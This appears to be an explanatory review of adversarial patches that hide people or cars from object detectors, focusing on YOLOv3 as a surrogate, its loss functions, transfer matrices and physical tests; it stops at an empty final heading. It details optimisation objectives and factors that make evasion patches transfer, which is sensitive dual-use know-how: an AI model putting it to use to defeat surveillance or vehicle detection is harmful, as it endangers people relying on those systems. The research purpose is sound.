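# Transfer of adversarial attacks from YOLOv3 to other vision models

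## Object detectors, adversarial patches and surrogate models

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern, confined to a bounded area, that an attacker optimises to make a computer vision model err when the pattern appears in the image. The best-known kind hides people from object detectors. When a person holds a printed square in front of their body, the detector no longer draws a box around them. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) demonstrated this on the detector YOLOv2. Its method is the usual baseline in later papers, which call it AdvPatch.

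An attacker normally needs to read a model's weights, the numbers the network has learned, to compute an adversarial patch. The target system often runs a model whose weights outsiders cannot see. Researchers therefore make the patch on a surrogate model and test whether it also works on other models. The surrogate is often YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018 with public weights.

### What a detector outputs

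An image classifier returns one score per category for the whole picture. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, category and confidence, and the number of boxes varies with the picture. *Fast R-CNN* (2015), which introduced one of the earlier neural detectors, attributes the extra difficulty of detection to localisation, because the system has to process many candidate locations and still place its boxes accurately. Segmentation models assign a category to every pixel.

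To fool a classifier, an attacker has to make one wrong label score highest. Hiding an object from a detector requires suppressing every box that covers it, and hiding it from a segmentation model requires changing the predicted labels across a whole region of pixels.

Detectors and the people who evaluate them both use intersection over union (IoU) to measure how much two boxes overlap. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

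### YOLOv3 step by step

YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once". It is a one-stage detector, meaning that it predicts all its boxes in a single pass over the image. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) presented the third version, *YOLOv3*, in a short technical report as a set of small changes to YOLOv2.

The image first goes through the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. YOLOv3's backbone is Darknet-53, named for its 53 convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns. Five of these layers each halve the resolution, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels shrinks to a map of 13 by 13 cells. Redmon and Farhadi also tested Darknet-53 on its own as a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top-ranked label was correct 77.2% of the time, close to ResNet-152's 77.6%, and it ran about twice as fast.

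YOLOv3 predicts boxes on three grids, the coarsest of which has 13 by 13 cells. To make the next grid, the network takes features from two layers back, doubles their resolution and joins them to a map of the same size from earlier in the backbone, which gives 26 by 26 cells. Repeating the step gives 52 by 52. The enlarged map provides information about what is in the picture, and the earlier map adds fine detail.

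Every cell on every grid proposes three boxes. Each proposal starts from a prior, or anchor box, which is a standard shape that the network then adjusts. Redmon and Farhadi obtained nine priors by clustering the labelled boxes in COCO, a dataset with 80 object categories, and gave three to each grid. The smallest measures 10 by 13 pixels and the largest 373 by 326. For a 416 by 416 image the number of candidates is

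3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 3 × 3,549 = 10,647,

the figure that Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, also give in their study of attacks on the last stage of detection. The count depends on the input size. At 608 by 608, the setting behind Redmon and Farhadi's best accuracy figures, the grids have 19, 38 and 76 cells a side and the total is 22,743.

Each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The four box numbers t_x, t_y, t_w and t_h shift and stretch the prior:

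horizontal centre = c_x + σ(t_x)  
vertical centre = c_y + σ(t_y)  
width of the box = p_w · e^(t_w)  
height of the box = p_h · e^(t_h)

Here c_x and c_y are the coordinates of the cell's corner, and p_w and p_h are the prior's width and height. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell.

The objectness score is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. In training, the target is 1 for the prior that overlaps a labelled object the most. Training ignores other priors that overlap the object by more than 0.5. The remaining priors, which cover nearly the whole grid, match no object, and only their objectness error counts. The network therefore learns to keep the score low almost everywhere.

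YOLOv3 scores each of the 80 classes independently, whereas many classifiers force their scores to add up to one. Redmon and Farhadi chose this design so that a box could carry overlapping labels such as "woman" and "person". *Phantom Sponges* (2022), another attack paper, describes objectness as Pr(Object) and the class score as Pr(Class | Object), the probability of the class given that there is an object. Multiplying the two gives the box's confidence, which Wang and colleagues define as objectness times the highest class score.

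The detector then reduces thousands of candidate boxes to a handful, first discarding every box whose objectness is below a preset threshold. A box with objectness 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.95 has a confidence of about 0.86, the product of the two. If something in the image lowers objectness to 0.3, confidence falls to about 0.29 even though the class score is unchanged, and a detector with an objectness threshold of 0.5 discards the box.

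Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Within each category, it sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. To hide a person, a patch must bring all the overlapping candidates below the confidence threshold, because if it suppresses only the best box, the next-best one takes its place.

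### Other detector families

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard two-stage detector. In the first stage, a small region proposal network slides over the feature map and scores nine anchors at each position for objectness, without assigning a category. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, so about 21,600 anchors. The second stage takes as few as 300 of the resulting proposals per image, classifies each region and refines its box.

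SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) is a one-stage detector that, like YOLOv3, uses preset boxes at several scales. It scores each box for every object category and for background, with no separate objectness score, and then applies non-maximum suppression.

DETR-type detectors do not use anchors or a duplicate-removal step. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) built a model that outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image, and labels the surplus "no object". Training matches each real object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. The transformer layers compare all parts of the image with each other, so distant context can influence any box.

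The first stage of Faster R-CNN computes a score similar to YOLOv3's objectness score, but SSD and DETR do not. A patch that lowers objectness on YOLOv3 can therefore transfer to SSD and DETR only by changing the image features from which they compute class scores.

Other developers have since extended the YOLO series to YOLO26, and as of 2026 YOLOv3 is well behind current detectors. Attack researchers still use it. For example, *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors, includes it alongside YOLOv2, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and a DETR-type model.

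### Surrogates, targets and the threat model

The terms "surrogate model" and "target model" come from research on classifiers. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the surrogate as the model on which the attacker generates the adversarial input, and the target as the model under attack. An altered image that the surrogate misclassifies transfers if the target also misclassifies it. A detector has no single label to get wrong, so applying this definition to detection requires deciding what counts as an error: a missing box, a wrong category, or a box around nothing. Hiding attacks try to make boxes disappear, while appearing attacks try to produce boxes around nothing.

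Most work on attacking classifiers uses faint changes spread over the whole image, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. In a patch attack, the attacker may choose any colours inside a bounded region but may change nothing outside it. People can see the patch, but it can be a physical object in front of a camera, whereas a faint change to every pixel requires access to the image file. Adversarial camouflage extends the region to the whole surface of an object, usually a vehicle.

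In a white-box test, the target is the same model that the attacker used to make the patch. The attacker can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the detector's scores, and adjust the pattern repeatedly. In a black-box test, the attacker does not use the target's weights to make the patch, even if they are available. *T-SEA* (2022), for example, attacked eight detectors one at a time and treated the other seven as black boxes in each round. Nearly all laboratory results on transfer similarly simulate black-box conditions with models whose weights the experimenters could have used.

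A black-box attacker does not have to rely on transfer if the target returns its scores, because the attacker can submit an image, read the scores, change the patch and try again. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack of this type that uses only the scores and works under a fixed query limit. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker finishes the patch on the surrogate before presenting it to the target, and so gets no feedback from the target along the way. Querying is possible when a detector runs as an online service, but mostly impossible for someone walking past a surveillance camera. Some methods use a surrogate's gradients to guide their queries, so their success rates do not measure transfer alone.

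### How researchers score an attack

Average precision (AP) is the usual measure of a detector's accuracy. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right category and its IoU with a labelled box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. AP summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over all categories. Papers on hiding people from detectors generally report AP for the person class, and a lower value under attack means a stronger attack.

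Benchmarks calculate average precision (AP) differently. According to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023), the older PASCAL VOC benchmark samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall, while COCO samples it at 101 and also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. COCO also makes no distinction between AP and mAP. For the same YOLOv3 detector on the same data, Redmon and Farhadi reported 33.0 on the full COCO average and 57.9 at the single threshold of 0.5. AP figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when no adversarial patch is involved.

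Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack meets a stated criterion. For a hiding attack, the criterion might be that no box above a certain confidence covers the person, or that the detector loses the person in a given number of consecutive video frames. The denominator also varies. Gu and colleagues describe a common measure for classifiers, the fooling rate, which counts only inputs that already fooled the surrogate. If 80 of 100 images fool the surrogate and 40 of those 80 also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, although the attack worked on the target in only 40 of 100 attempts.

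A patch can lower AP and still have a success rate of zero. In a hypothetical test set of ten photographs with one person in each, the detector without a patch finds all ten people at a confidence of 0.9 and reports nothing else, so AP is 100. With the patch, five people stay at 0.9 and five drop to 0.6, while two false "person" boxes appear in the background at 0.8. Ranked by confidence, the detections are now five correct, two false and five correct. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and its maximum after that is 10/12, or 0.83, so AP falls to about 92. But every person still has a box above 0.5. If success means leaving the person without such a box, the patch fails in all ten photographs and its success rate is zero.

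AP can also stay high when a patch succeeds. If the patch had lowered the scores of all ten people from 0.9 to 0.3 without creating any false boxes, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed everyone, but AP would still have been 100, provided the evaluation kept the low-scoring boxes. Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that AP depends only on the order of the detections within each class. Recall at a fixed threshold is more informative for someone who wants to know whether an alarm would go off.

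### Why a control patch is needed

Covering part of an object with a patch makes the object harder to detect, whatever the patch's pattern. Even a plain grey card over someone's chest hides some of the evidence that a person is there. To separate this effect from the effect of the adversarial pattern, researchers repeat the test with a control patch of the same size in the same position, using either a plain colour or a random pattern.

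Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise as a control for their adversarial patches. They measured recall on photographs of pedestrians with YOLOv2, the model on which they had made the patches, at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Recall without a patch was 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the labels. The noise patch lowered it to 87.14% and the best adversarial patch lowered it to 26.46%. An arbitrary pattern therefore accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost, and the optimisation accounts for the other 61. The control matters more for a weaker patch, optimised against the class score alone, which left recall at 77.58%. That is 22 points below the result for clean photographs but fewer than 10 below the result for noise.

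The choice of control determines what the comparison isolates. A plain grey patch tests only the effect of covering part of the person. Random noise also adds texture, which may itself disturb a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which studies patterns built from patches of flat colour, takes its reference AP from random patterns in the same palette, so the difference reflects the arrangement of the shapes and not the colours. Changing the background in that study raised AP even for the unoptimised patterns, probably because cutting out the figures had left a strong border around them. A control therefore has to be measured separately in each setting. It also has to be measured for each detector, since models differ in how well they detect a partly hidden person. When comparing YOLO versions, the Voronoi study therefore reports each model's loss relative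 to that model's own result on the reference patterns.

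## Why researchers train patches on YOLOv3

An adversarial patch usually starts as random colours. An optimiser then changes the colours in small steps until the surrogate model's detection scores fall. Most methods for hiding people solve some version of this problem:

minimise over P:  E[ S( f( A(P, x, t) ) ) ] + λ · TV(P)

P is the patch, x is a training photograph and t is a random transformation, such as a change of size, angle or brightness. The function A pastes the transformed patch onto the photograph, and f is the surrogate detector. S condenses the detector's thousands of outputs into one number that is high when the detector finds the object. E is the average over photographs and transformations, TV measures how rough the patch is, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

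Averaging over photographs keeps the patch from working only on one person in one scene. Averaging over transformations (expectation over transformation) prepares it for changes in lighting and viewpoint. Thys and colleagues first ran the detector on each photograph and placed the patch on every person the detector found, so they did not need hand-labelled images.

Papers differ mainly in their choice of S. Thys and colleagues used the highest objectness score in the image. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, added up a penalty over all candidate boxes:

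S = Σ max(s_i + 1, 0)²

Here s_i is the raw score of candidate i, and a positive value means that the detector reports an object. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, one at −0.5 adds 0.25, and one at −3 adds nothing, so the optimiser does not lower scores that are already far below the detection threshold. With the maximum, the optimiser lowers one box at a time in each photograph, moving to the next-highest box once the first has fallen. Both versions therefore work towards suppressing every box that covers the person.

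The smoothness term is the total variation of the patch, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √[ (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ]

A camera at a distance blurs fine pixel noise, so a printed patch that relied on it would stop working. Wu and colleagues had another reason for the smoothness term. Their patch shrinks when pasted onto a small figure, which leaves some of its pixels with almost no influence on the image. The term ties those pixels to their neighbours.

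### How gradients reach the patch

When developers train a detector, backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights. To make a patch, researchers hold the weights fixed and carry the same calculation back to the image. If x′ is the photograph with the patch on it, the chain rule gives

∂S/∂P = ∂S/∂f · ∂f/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂P

The first factor describes how the score depends on the detector's outputs, the second how the outputs depend on the image, and the third how the image depends on the patch. Computing the second factor requires the surrogate's weights, and computing the third requires the pasting, rotation and scaling to be differentiable.

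Non-maximum suppression sorts and deletes boxes, which makes it awkward to differentiate. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) used the scores from before that step and before the logistic function. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Using the raw score avoids this loss of gradient on confident detections.

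### Why objectness is convenient to attack

Suppose YOLOv3 gives a box an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8. Multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.72. If a patch lowers objectness to 0.2 without changing the class score, confidence drops to 0.16 and the box disappears.

Lowering the "person" class score to 0.2 instead of lowering objectness would also remove the "person" label, since an objectness of 0.9 would give it a confidence of only 0.18. But if the patch also raised the "teddy bear" score to 0.7, the box would remain under that label with a confidence of 0.63. Objectness multiplies the score of every class, so at an objectness of 0.2 no label can have a confidence above 0.2.

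Thys and colleagues ran into this problem on YOLOv2. When they minimised the product of objectness and the class score, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a patch to transfer poorly to models trained without that category. Minimising objectness alone produced their strongest patch, which left recall at 26.46%, compared with 39.31% when they minimised the product.

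Most later researchers also used objectness in their losses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the losses of ten patch methods, including its own. Eight use objectness in some form, and the other two use the class score without it. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which camouflages vehicles, multiplies objectness by class confidence but takes the highest result over all classes, so that giving the car another label does not count as success.

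Cao and colleagues point out that a score-based loss may suppress the box that fits the person well but leave a poorly fitting one with moderate confidence. AP then falls, although the detector still finds the person. They also tried minimising only the overlap with the person's true box. This failed even on a single image, where IoU fell to around 0.6 but confidence stayed high enough for detection. Their own loss multiplies objectness, class score and IoU together.

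### Detectors without an objectness score

Several later detectors in the YOLO series have no objectness score to attack. Bayer and colleagues optimised patches on 28 real-time detectors and had to change the loss to suit each group:

| Detector | Score that the patch minimises |
|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | Highest objectness score |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR | Highest class score |
| YOLOv10 | Highest class score from each of two output heads, added together |

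YOLOv10 has two heads because its training matches objects with predictions in two ways. One head learns to give several predictions per object. The other learns to give exactly one, so its output doesn't need non-maximum suppression. Bayer and colleagues did not test YOLOv3, but like YOLOv7, it needs non-maximum suppression.

In the earlier example, the patch hid the person by lowering objectness from 0.9 to 0.2 while the "person" score stayed at 0.8. YOLOv8 has no objectness score to multiply the class score by, so a class score of 0.8 is enough for it to report a person. If the patch still left the "person" score at 0.8, it would fail on YOLOv8.

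The effect may be broader, however, because the patch may also disturb the image features behind the class score. The two designs also use the class score differently. YOLOv3 learns it only at the locations of objects and relies on objectness to reject background. Without an objectness score, the class scores have to be low on background, so a pattern that makes a person resemble background could lower the person's class score. The loss alone therefore cannot predict whether a patch will transfer, and Bayer and colleagues did find transfer between groups with different losses. *AdvSerial* attributes the weaker transfer between detector families to mismatched output heads and training objectives, but it compares complete detectors, so it cannot separate these from other design differences.

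Two papers that both report attacking "objectness" may have optimised different quantities. Wu and colleagues call their loss an objectness loss for every detector, but the score measures whether a region contains an object of any kind only in two-stage models. In one-stage models, it is the strength of the "person" class.

### Reasons for choosing YOLOv3

Researchers need public weights to calculate the gradients, but many detectors besides YOLOv3 have them. Bayer and colleagues used official pretrained weights for all 28 of their detectors. YOLOv3 also has an objectness score, which is somewhat less common, although YOLOv2 and YOLOv7 have one too.

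YOLOv3's training loss is also easy to turn into an attack. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, optimised a texture for the whole surface of a car. They built their attack from the three parts of YOLOv3's loss (box position, objectness and class) and took their weights from an existing implementation. They introduce YOLOv3 simply as a widely used detector.

A detector's speed and memory use matter because every optimisation step runs a batch of photographs forwards and backwards through it. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) chose YOLOv5 as their surrogate because it was widely used, fast and light on memory, which they say keeps training feasible on consumer hardware. The same reasoning favours fast detectors in general, including ones newer than YOLOv3. Choosing a smaller model to save computation may even reduce transfer, since Bayer and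 colleagues found that larger models usually produced more transferable patches than smaller models of the same family.

Shared training data is more directly connected to transfer. The surrogate and all four black-box detectors in the FCA study had been pretrained on COCO. Bayer and colleagues cite an experiment by Staff and colleagues in which attacks transferred better between detectors that shared more training data. Shared data helps a YOLOv3 patch work against other COCO models, but it would equally help a patch made on any of those models. Laboratory results may therefore overstate transfer to a commercial system trained on private data.

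Some other researchers use YOLOv3 because earlier papers did. Suryanto and colleagues optimised their camouflage on YOLOv3 to match two camouflage papers, FCA and DAS, and used the same simulated town and car. This is sound practice because keeping the surrogate the same makes it more likely that a difference in results comes from the method. But it also keeps an old model in use, whether or not another would transfer better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still includes YOLOv3 among its detectors, alongside YOLOv8 and YOLOv9.

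None of these reasons shows that YOLOv3 is a particularly good surrogate. Showing that would require testing patches trained on different surrogates against the same target. Wu and colleagues did this with four versions of Faster R-CNN. On one version, AP for people was 82.2 without a patch and 50.0 with a plain grey one. Their YOLOv3 patch lowered it to 31.5, so its pattern did transfer, but their YOLOv2 patch lowered it to 21.5. The YOLOv2 patch also beat the YOLOv3 patch on the other three versions.

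Cao and colleagues found a different ranking when they made patches with the T-SEA method on several surrogates. They counted an image as a success if at least one person in it had no overlapping detection box. Against Faster R-CNN, the YOLOv3 patch succeeded in 47.77% of images and the YOLOv2 patch in 26.03%, although mAP was practically the same for both, at 53.40 and 53.39. The patch made on SSD, an older one-stage detector, had a higher success rate than the YOLOv3 patch on four of the six other detectors that were black-box targets for both, and came within one percentage point of it on the other two. YOLOv3 is therefore a workable surrogate, but it is popular mostly because it is convenient.

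### Suppressing objects at a distance

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, used YOLOv3 to test whether a patch has to cover an object to hide it. Their patch could appear anywhere in the image, and they wanted it to suppress detection of every object in view. They wrote that they could have used other detectors.

They did not choose a particular score to lower. They took the loss that developers minimise when training YOLOv3 and maximised it for the correct labels:

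maximise over P:  E[ J( f( A(P, x, t) ), y ) ]

J is the training loss and y is the set of true boxes and categories. Every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses every object. An earlier method, DPatch, instead trained the patch towards false labels in which the patch was the only object. Lee and Kolter suspected that this goal was too easy to satisfy, because the detector could report the patch with high confidence and still detect everything else.

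The researchers compared DPatch with their own method on COCO, restricting patches to valid image colours and pasting them at random positions. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3's mAP was 40.9 without a patch, 26.8 with DPatch and 7.2 with their patch. At a threshold of 0.001, the figures were 55.4, 39.6 and 13.8. They also showed a printed patch suppressing detections in live webcam video, including detections of moving objects, but gave no success rate. The printed patch had less effect on objects farther away and could not remove sufficiently confident detections.

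A patch can affect the detection of objects it doesn't cover because each output of a deep detector has a large receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. This field often covers much or all of the image. During training, the network can learn to use an object's surroundings as evidence, for instance that a shape on a road is probably a car, and an attacker can exploit this use of context.

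False boxes at the patch also lower mAP, and Lee and Kolter's plots show that the patch attracted most of the candidate boxes, so the fall in mAP does not prove that every distant object disappeared. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) removed this ambiguity in an experiment on YOLOv2, reported in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a patch in the top-left corner, used only images in which it did not touch the objects under attack, and ignored false boxes at the patch. With a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.04 to 55.42. A white patch and a random-noise patch left it at about 76, so the fall came from the optimised pattern. Scores for trains and aeroplanes fell the most, by around 35 points each, perhaps because they tend to appear in predictable surroundings.

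Saha and colleagues then restricted the detector's use of context by shrinking the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single position, which narrowed the receptive field. They optimised new corner patches to work across many images. On the normal YOLOv2, these patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. On the restricted version they did not lower mAP, which was 59.55 before the attack and 59.57 after it. However, the restriction itself had lowered mAP on clean images by about 17 points, nearly as much as the attack lowered it on the normal model. A gentler defence, which penalised the influence of pixels outside each object's box during training, kept clean mAP at 76.09, and the attack reduced it only to 64.84.

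These experiments concern patches placed away from the objects. A patch on a person's chest lies inside the person's bounding box, where it can affect even a detector that doesn't use the surroundings.

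## Digital tests of transfer from one detector to another

To measure transfer across many detectors, researchers train a patch against each one and test every patch on all of them. The results fill a grid called a transfer matrix, usually with one row per surrogate and one column per target. The diagonal cells are white-box tests, and the rest are black-box tests. A row shows how widely one detector's patch works, and a column shows how well one detector resists patches trained against the others.

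### The AdvPatch matrix

*T-SEA*, which proposes a new way to train patches, includes a matrix for the older AdvPatch method as a baseline. The matrix covers eight detectors: YOLOv2 to YOLOv5, reduced "tiny" versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and SSD. The researchers trained the patches on 614 photographs from the INRIA pedestrian dataset and tested them on another 288. They treated each detector's boxes on the clean photographs as correct, so every detector starts at an mAP of 100.

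They also tested a plain grey patch of the same size on each detector. Averaging those results over the same seven targets gives a control for each surrogate:

| Surrogate | mAP on the surrogate itself | Mean mAP on the other seven | Mean mAP with a grey patch | Effect of the pattern on the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.62 | 26.75 | 75.8 | 49.1 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 36.17 | 73.9 | 37.7 |
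| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 36.46 | 75.0 | 38.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 48.25 | 72.9 | 24.7 |
| SSD | 15.10 | 51.61 | 74.3 | 22.7 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50 | 55.90 | 73.6 | 17.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 57.19 | 73.7 | 16.6 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.39 | 61.83 | 73.1 | 11.3 |

YOLOv3 was the second-weakest of the eight surrogates. Its patch worked well on YOLOv3 itself, so failed optimisation does not explain the weak transfer. In general, white-box strength was a poor predictor of transfer. Of the eight patches, the YOLOv3-tiny patch had the strongest effect on its own detector and the weakest on the others.

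Most of what the YOLOv3 patch did to other detectors came from covering people. With the grey patch, average mAP on the seven targets was

(67.75 + 80.69 + 75.22 + 76.89 + 81.86 + 61.75 + 72.05) / 7 = 73.74

The YOLOv3 patch lowered the average by 42.81 points, to 57.19. Covering alone, measured with a grey patch, accounts for 26.26 of those points, and the adversarial pattern accounts for the other 16.55. On YOLOv3 itself, the pattern accounted for 62.33 points, the difference between 76.22 with the grey patch and 13.89 with the adversarial one, so a little over a quarter of its effect transferred. The 16.55-point estimate changes slightly with the control, to 15.6 with a white patch and 17.8 with random noise.

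The average also combines very different results for different targets. Compared with grey, the YOLOv3 pattern lowered YOLOv3-tiny's score by 29.5 points, but Faster R-CNN's by only 10.3, YOLOv5's by 11.4 and SSD's by 12.3. The Faster R-CNN pattern lost little of its effect in transfer, lowering its own detector's score by 53.1 points and the other seven detectors' scores by 49.1 on average.

YOLOv3 was more vulnerable as a target than one might expect from its results as a surrogate. Patches from the other seven detectors lowered its mAP to 49.2 on average, 27 points below its result with a grey patch. Relative to grey, the YOLOv2 patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 36.0 points, whereas the YOLOv3 patch lowered YOLOv2's by only 15.9. Patches also did not always transfer well within the same family. YOLOv3's mAP was 66.12 with the YOLOv3-tiny patch and 23.37 with the patch from Faster R-CNN, a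 two-stage detector.

### Studies that found more transfer, or none

Wu and colleagues built a similar matrix on COCO photographs, this time measuring AP for people against human labels. YOLOv3 had an AP of 81.6 without a patch and 65.6 with a grey one. Its own patch lowered AP to 17.8, and the YOLOv2 patch was almost as effective, lowering it to 18.1. The YOLOv3 patch reduced AP on YOLOv2 to 20.0, compared with 48.0 with a grey patch. In both matrices, the pattern had a larger effect when transferred from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 than from YOLOv3 to YOLOv2.

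The two matrices give different results for Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues made patches on two standard versions of it, which left YOLOv3 with an average precision (AP) of 57.6 and 40.2, or 8 and 25 points lower than with the grey patch. The corresponding gap in the *T-SEA* matrix is 53 points. Both studies measured AP, but they used different photographs, losses and versions of Faster R-CNN, and Wu and colleagues also trained their Faster R-CNN patches on reduced images. Faster R-CNN's first place in the AdvPatch matrix may therefore depend on how the researchers set it up.

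In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) found much less transfer in a physical test. He made one repeating pattern using YOLOv2 and another using YOLOv3, printed each across a shirt, and filmed one person wearing each shirt for about 200 frames. A frame counted as a success for the attack if the detector did not report a person at a confidence of 0.4 or higher.

| Surrogate for the pattern | Success on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv3 | Success on Faster R-CNN |
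|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 100% | 0% |

Here YOLOv3 was the better surrogate, and the direction that had worked best in the two digital matrices failed completely.

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, also found weak transfer from YOLOv2. They displayed patches on screens attached to a parked car and filmed it across a quarter circle. Success meant that the detector did not label the car as a car, so a frame in which it became a "bus" also counted. They trained separate patches to lower the objectness score, the class score and the product of the two:

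| Score that the patch minimises | Success on YOLOv2 | Success on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40% | 10.5% |
| Class | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| Objectness times class | 80% | 11.7% |

The attack did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. On YOLOv3 it worked well from behind the car but badly from the side, so the modest success rates are averages over very different viewing angles.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

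Niederhut attributes this to the metric. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence for that explanation, because they scored the same photographs of printed shirts by both AP and success rate. The shirts lowered AP considerably, partly because the detectors often split one person into several partial boxes instead of missing the person. By success rate, shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern worked about half the time on YOLOv2 and transferred poorly to other detectors.

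An attack can also transfer to another detector and still have a success rate of zero. Niederhut copied the design by Wu and colleagues onto a shirt and ran it through his own test. It succeeded in no frames on any detector, yet it lowered Faster R-CNN's mean confidence to 0.73, compared with 0.98 for a checkerboard control shirt. Niederhut's own two patterns lowered it less, to 0.87 and 0.93. All of these averages are well above 0.4, so the success rate does not distinguish between them.

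The threshold matters for some pairs of detectors and not for others. Niederhut entered a confidence of zero for every frame without a detection. On YOLOv2, the YOLOv3 shirt hid the person in 53% of frames and mean confidence was 0.24, so the detections in the remaining 47% averaged about

0.24 / 0.47 = 0.51

That is only slightly above 0.4, and a system with a higher confidence threshold would have missed the person more often. For the YOLOv2 shirt on YOLOv3, however, mean confidence was at least 0.99, so the attack would have failed at any ordinary threshold.

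Such high confidence may hide an effect on the detector's raw score. The logistic function turns a raw score of 7 into 0.999 and a raw score of 5 into 0.993, so a pattern could lower the raw score substantially and barely change the reported confidence. Niederhut filmed one person close to the camera and in full view. Pedestrian datasets include people who are small, distant or partly hidden, and detectors may give them much lower confidence scores even without a pattern. The same fall in raw score could then make the detector miss them. This could explain why Niederhut's result was zero despite the large AP losses in the digital tests, but he did not test people who were harder to detect.

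Patch area is a weaker explanation for the differences in transfer. The *T-SEA* comparison kept patch sizes equal across detectors, and transfer still varied widely. In Niederhut's test, one shirt succeeded in every frame on YOLOv3 and in none on Faster R-CNN, although it covered the same part of the person. His patterns also covered more of the body than an ordinary square patch does, so they should have transferred better if area were decisive.

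Niederhut nevertheless concluded that area is the main factor in an attack's success, based on an experiment with ordinary patches on YOLOv2. He trained one patch at a larger size relative to the person and another at a smaller size, then printed each in a large and a small version:

| Size in training | Success when printed large | Success when printed small |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 43% | 22% |
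| Smaller | 0% | 2% |

Printing the better patch larger roughly doubled its success, but patch size in training had a greater effect than printed size. Even when printed small, the better patch outperformed the other patch printed large.

The studies trained their patches very differently. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and penalised every candidate box in which the detector still found a person. Niederhut used 130 photographs and lowered the highest confidence in the "person" class. Hoory and colleagues used 471 frames of a single car. A patch trained on few images can more easily overfit to those images and to the surrogate, which would help it in the white-box test but not elsewhere. In the car experiment, minimising the product of the objectness and class scores doubled success on YOLOv2 but did not improve it on YOLOv3.

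The choice of optimiser alone can change the results in a transfer matrix. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, *T-SEA* reports a black-box mean of 48.25 for AdvPatch with Adam, a common optimiser, and 32.93 with BIM, which takes repeated steps of a fixed size. This 15-point gap is larger than the gap between YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 as surrogates in the AdvPatch matrix. Any ranking of surrogates may therefore partly reflect how well the training recipe suits each model.

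Another difference is that Niederhut and Hoory et al. tested physical objects through a camera. The camera cannot have destroyed Niederhut's patterns altogether, because they had 89% and 100% success on the detectors he used to make them, but it may have removed details that mattered only for transfer. His YOLOv2 pattern was sensitive to lost detail even on YOLOv2, where shrinking the video frames to a quarter of their width and height cut its success from 89% to 7%.

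This sensitivity also complicates his attempt to replicate earlier work. He took screenshots of three published clothing designs, including the one by Wu and colleagues, and none worked even on YOLOv2. The images in the papers may have been too small to preserve the patterns, so his failed replications are weak evidence against the original results. His transfer tests are more informative because they used his own full-quality patterns.

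### Newer detectors and the size of the surrogate

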